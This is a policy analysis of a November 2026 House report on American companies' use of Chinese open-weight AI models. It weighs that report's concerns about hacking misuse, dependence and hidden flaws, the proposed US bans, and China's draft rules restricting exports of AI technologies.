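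On 20 November 2026 Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees had begun investigating in April. They received classified briefings, met developers, security executives and researchers, and obtained documents from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

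Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American infrastructure, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. It also reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid or had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. In a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen acknowledged the attractions of such models, including competitive performance, lower costs and greater customisation.

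The three companies are good evidence that established American businesses rely on Chinese models for ordinary work, but they cannot show how common the practice is. The committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive". A wider count would be difficult because a company can rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing its origin, which also makes licence terms hard to trace.

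### Misuse by attackers and the report's other concerns

Only part of the House report is about attackers. The chairmen cite an American AI company's September finding that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. They add that someone could strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

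The chairmen conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Mythos Preview was then five months old, within AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months. The comparison supports concern about the model's capabilities, but it does not show that the gap has nearly closed. It also comes from a competitor of Z.AI. However, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, separately called the model the most capable open-weight one yet at hacking.

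The chairmen also describe attacks in South Korea in late September and early October, when someone breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions. According to press reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is more worrying than a test score because the attacks had real victims. But it does not establish that the attacker needed open weights, since DeepSeek also offers its models as a hosted service.

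The chairmen's other main concern is dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that Chinese developers, with help from the state, offer cheap models at a loss and can impose stricter terms once customers rely on them. They cite new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, as Kimi K3's does.

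The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can keep running downloaded weights even if the developer stops supporting them, and it can often switch to another model without replacing equipment, whereas dropping Huawei meant replacing the machinery on thousands of radio towers. But the company may have spent months adapting its product to the first model and will probably want newer versions, so a change in terms would still be costly.

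Espionage is a separate risk. Just Security notes that a Chinese model running entirely on American hardware sends no data to China. It could still have security flaws or repeat propaganda. The security company CrowdStrike found that prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government made DeepSeek's R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws. Such flaws could harm a company even if no attacker was involved in choosing the model and nobody ever misused R1 for hacking.

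### The proposed bans and the objections

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. They also recommend finding out which models organisations already run, sharing information about threats, and penalising distillation.

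The bans would address dependence and hidden flaws much better than misuse, because they would bind companies that want government work, but a hacker could keep using the same weights. They also might not deprive Chinese developers of revenue, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid them nothing. Sharing threat information is more useful against attackers because it helps potential victims whatever model the attacker uses.

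Criminals can download American open models too, so an American alternative to Chinese models would not prevent misuse by itself. It would help if its developer tested it more thoroughly before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, or withheld dangerous abilities. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

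Just Security accepts that Chinese models are risky but argues that a rushed ban would fail, because it could not recall downloaded weights and would look arbitrary without published evidence. It wants the government to first test Chinese models routinely and develop standards, which it says would cost about $60 million a year. Microsoft is the only major cloud provider that has publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1.

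Another article in Just Security, on blanket bans on software exports, opposes controls on American open models because developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted the weights, which would end open access, and because the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. This objection is strong for a model no more dangerous than those already available, but weaker for a much more dangerous one, since keeping it from foreigners for some months might give defenders time to prepare.

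Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for abandoning export controls that don't achieve their aims, and says that companies providing access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. The second point fits the hacking cases, except where attackers run models privately or use providers outside American jurisdiction.

### China's draft export controls

China's government has also begun to treat some AI abilities as too dangerous to export freely. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies, along with biotechnology and solar power technologies, to its catalogue of controlled exports. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) explains that the catalogue has two lists. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, and exports of restricted ones are subject to review.

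The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that China's draft export rules would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. A ministry spokesperson said the malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, and could fall into the hands of malicious groups. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that the draft would also restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

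How the controls would apply to a restricted model depends on how it reaches users abroad:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Weights already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence may be available |
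| Other installation on computers abroad | Within the controls |

With an automatic licence, a company can generally export as soon as it files the paperwork. The government would learn about a new open-weight release but would not normally review it. The draft also exempts APIs, whereas the American order of June treated hosted access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as an export.

The draft is therefore unlikely to stop most open-weight releases, but its effect on a general model that is very good at hacking, such as K3.1 Pro, is less clear. If the prohibited category covers such a model, a company could not release it under an automatic licence. If the category covers only software built specifically to produce malicious code, a company could not export the specialised tool but could publish a general model with much the same ability. In its explanation in Xinhua, the ministry does not say which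 reading is correct.

At 2.8 trillion parameters, K3.1 Pro is also above the proposed size limit. Moonshot published the weights in November, after the ministry announced the draft, so they will probably count as already public when the final rules take effect. In the meantime, exporters have to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. The official announcement from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), asks them to name the recipient, the destination and the expected value of the export. These questions, which make sense for a contract with one foreign company, are hard to answer for a free download open to the whole world.

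The Chinese government may go further. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July report by Reuters that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. If such limits led Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their strongest models, attackers elsewhere would have to wait longer for comparable ones. American companies that had built products on Chinese models would also lose access to new versions. The House chairmen are worried about this kind of dependence.
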